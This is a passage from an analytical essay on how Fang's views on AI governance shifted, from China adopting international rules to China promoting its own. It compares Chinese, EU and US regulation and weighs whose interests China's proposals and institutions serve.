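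"Essentially completed" was also premature as a description of China's AI law. China began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025, and in March 2026 People's Daily Overseas Edition described new national regulations and safety advisories for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. If the Collingridge dilemma is real, as Fang argued in 2023, no country can expect to finish its AI rules while the technology keeps changing. The 2024 claim is more plausible for the basic laws on data, security and platforms.

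With this change, Fang's emphasis also moved from China adopting international rules to China promoting rules itself. In 2019 he wanted China to bring its institutions into line with international practice (与国际接轨), partly because foreigners had doubts about Chinese AI. He thought some of those doubts were unfair, but that the best reply was rules that truly met international norms. In 2024 he and Zhong wrote of China using the Compact to put its own principles into practice and promote global cooperation.

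Fang and Zhong describe this move as going from "passive defense" at home to "active defense" aimed at globalization. The phrase is odd in an abstract otherwise about cooperation and a fairer digital order, because defence implies an opponent. It may just be the stock vocabulary of Chinese strategy, but it suggests that they see international rule-making partly as a way to protect China.

### Europe and the United States

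Fang's recorded views on European regulation date mainly from 2019, when he cited the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. He listed their four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) without criticizing any. In context, the guidelines serve as an example of others acting while China had not yet given the subject enough attention. Citing them also fits his advice to learn from international practice.

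Those guidelines were voluntary, but the EU adopted a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). This supports Fang's point that ethical principles need institutions able to enforce them, though he doesn't discuss the Act in either text.

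He doesn't assess American AI regulation in them either, so any ranking of the three systems attributed to him would be guesswork. His 2014 charge that Washington wanted to monopolize the rules is the closest thing to a claim that can be checked against American policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised to export American AI to allies and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. That is certainly a bid for influence, but the administration opposes global AI rules and isn't trying to write them all itself, so the charge fits only with some rewording. The American aim now looks more like spreading the technology and letting its use determine many of the terms.

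### Whose interests China's proposals serve

In 2014 Fang wrote that China would not seek to dominate the internet's rules. In 2019 he wanted China to supply the world with more "public goods" for AI, and the 2024 abstract ends with a reference to a more just and sustainable digital order. Critics of China's diplomacy counter that its proposals mainly serve China.

They have a case. The Shanghai academy's report says that countries should not use advanced chips and critical software as tools in geopolitical games. The principle is reasonable, but it is also a complaint about American export controls, which hurt Chinese companies more than anyone else. Official support for open source helps open models, where Chinese developers lead. The choice of forum matters as well. *Competition of regulatory paradigms in the field of AI* (Ramich, Potemkina and Demina, 2026) examines how a liberal and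 a state-centric model of regulation compete through the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. China isn't a member of the OECD, but in the ITU it has one vote, like every other government.

Chinese scholars reply that the proposals meet a real demand. In *全球人工智能治理的中国愿景* (on China's vision for global AI governance), Wang and Zhang (2025) of Peking University argue that China favours consultation over technological confrontation and common security over one country's monopoly. They say this responds to calls from the global South for a fair technological order. Jiang (2025), in *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors*, points to practical help, including work with developing countries on shared computing power through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Jiang also stresses China's support for the UN as the main channel, a position also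 found in China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025.

The reply is good on benefits, but it doesn't address Fang's 2014 claim, which was about who has control. A free Chinese model can save a Kenyan startup a lot of money, whatever Beijing gains from it. American policy is no less self-interested, and nobody expects governments to propose rules against their own interests.

Two institutions allow a partial check. The first is the World Internet Conference, which Fang has praised since its opening day. According to China Daily (2025), its permanent committee on AI has over 190 members from international organizations, think tanks, research institutions, professional associations and companies, and runs programmes on standards, on safety and governance, and on industry. This is the kind of mix that "plural stakeholders" might suggest. The committee's first chief chair is Wang Jian,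 the founder of Alibaba Cloud and director of a research laboratory in Zhejiang. A Chinese chair is natural for an organization based in Beijing and doesn't prove that China dictates the results, but it does make the committee a poor example of China stepping back.

The second is the World AI Cooperation Organization. China proposed it in July 2025 and hosted its founding in Shanghai in 2026. A separate organization in a Chinese city is harder to reconcile with a system centred on the UN, unless it only provides practical help and leaves rule-making to the UN. Fang's promise would be easier to believe if other members could set the organization's agenda, choose its leaders and outvote China.
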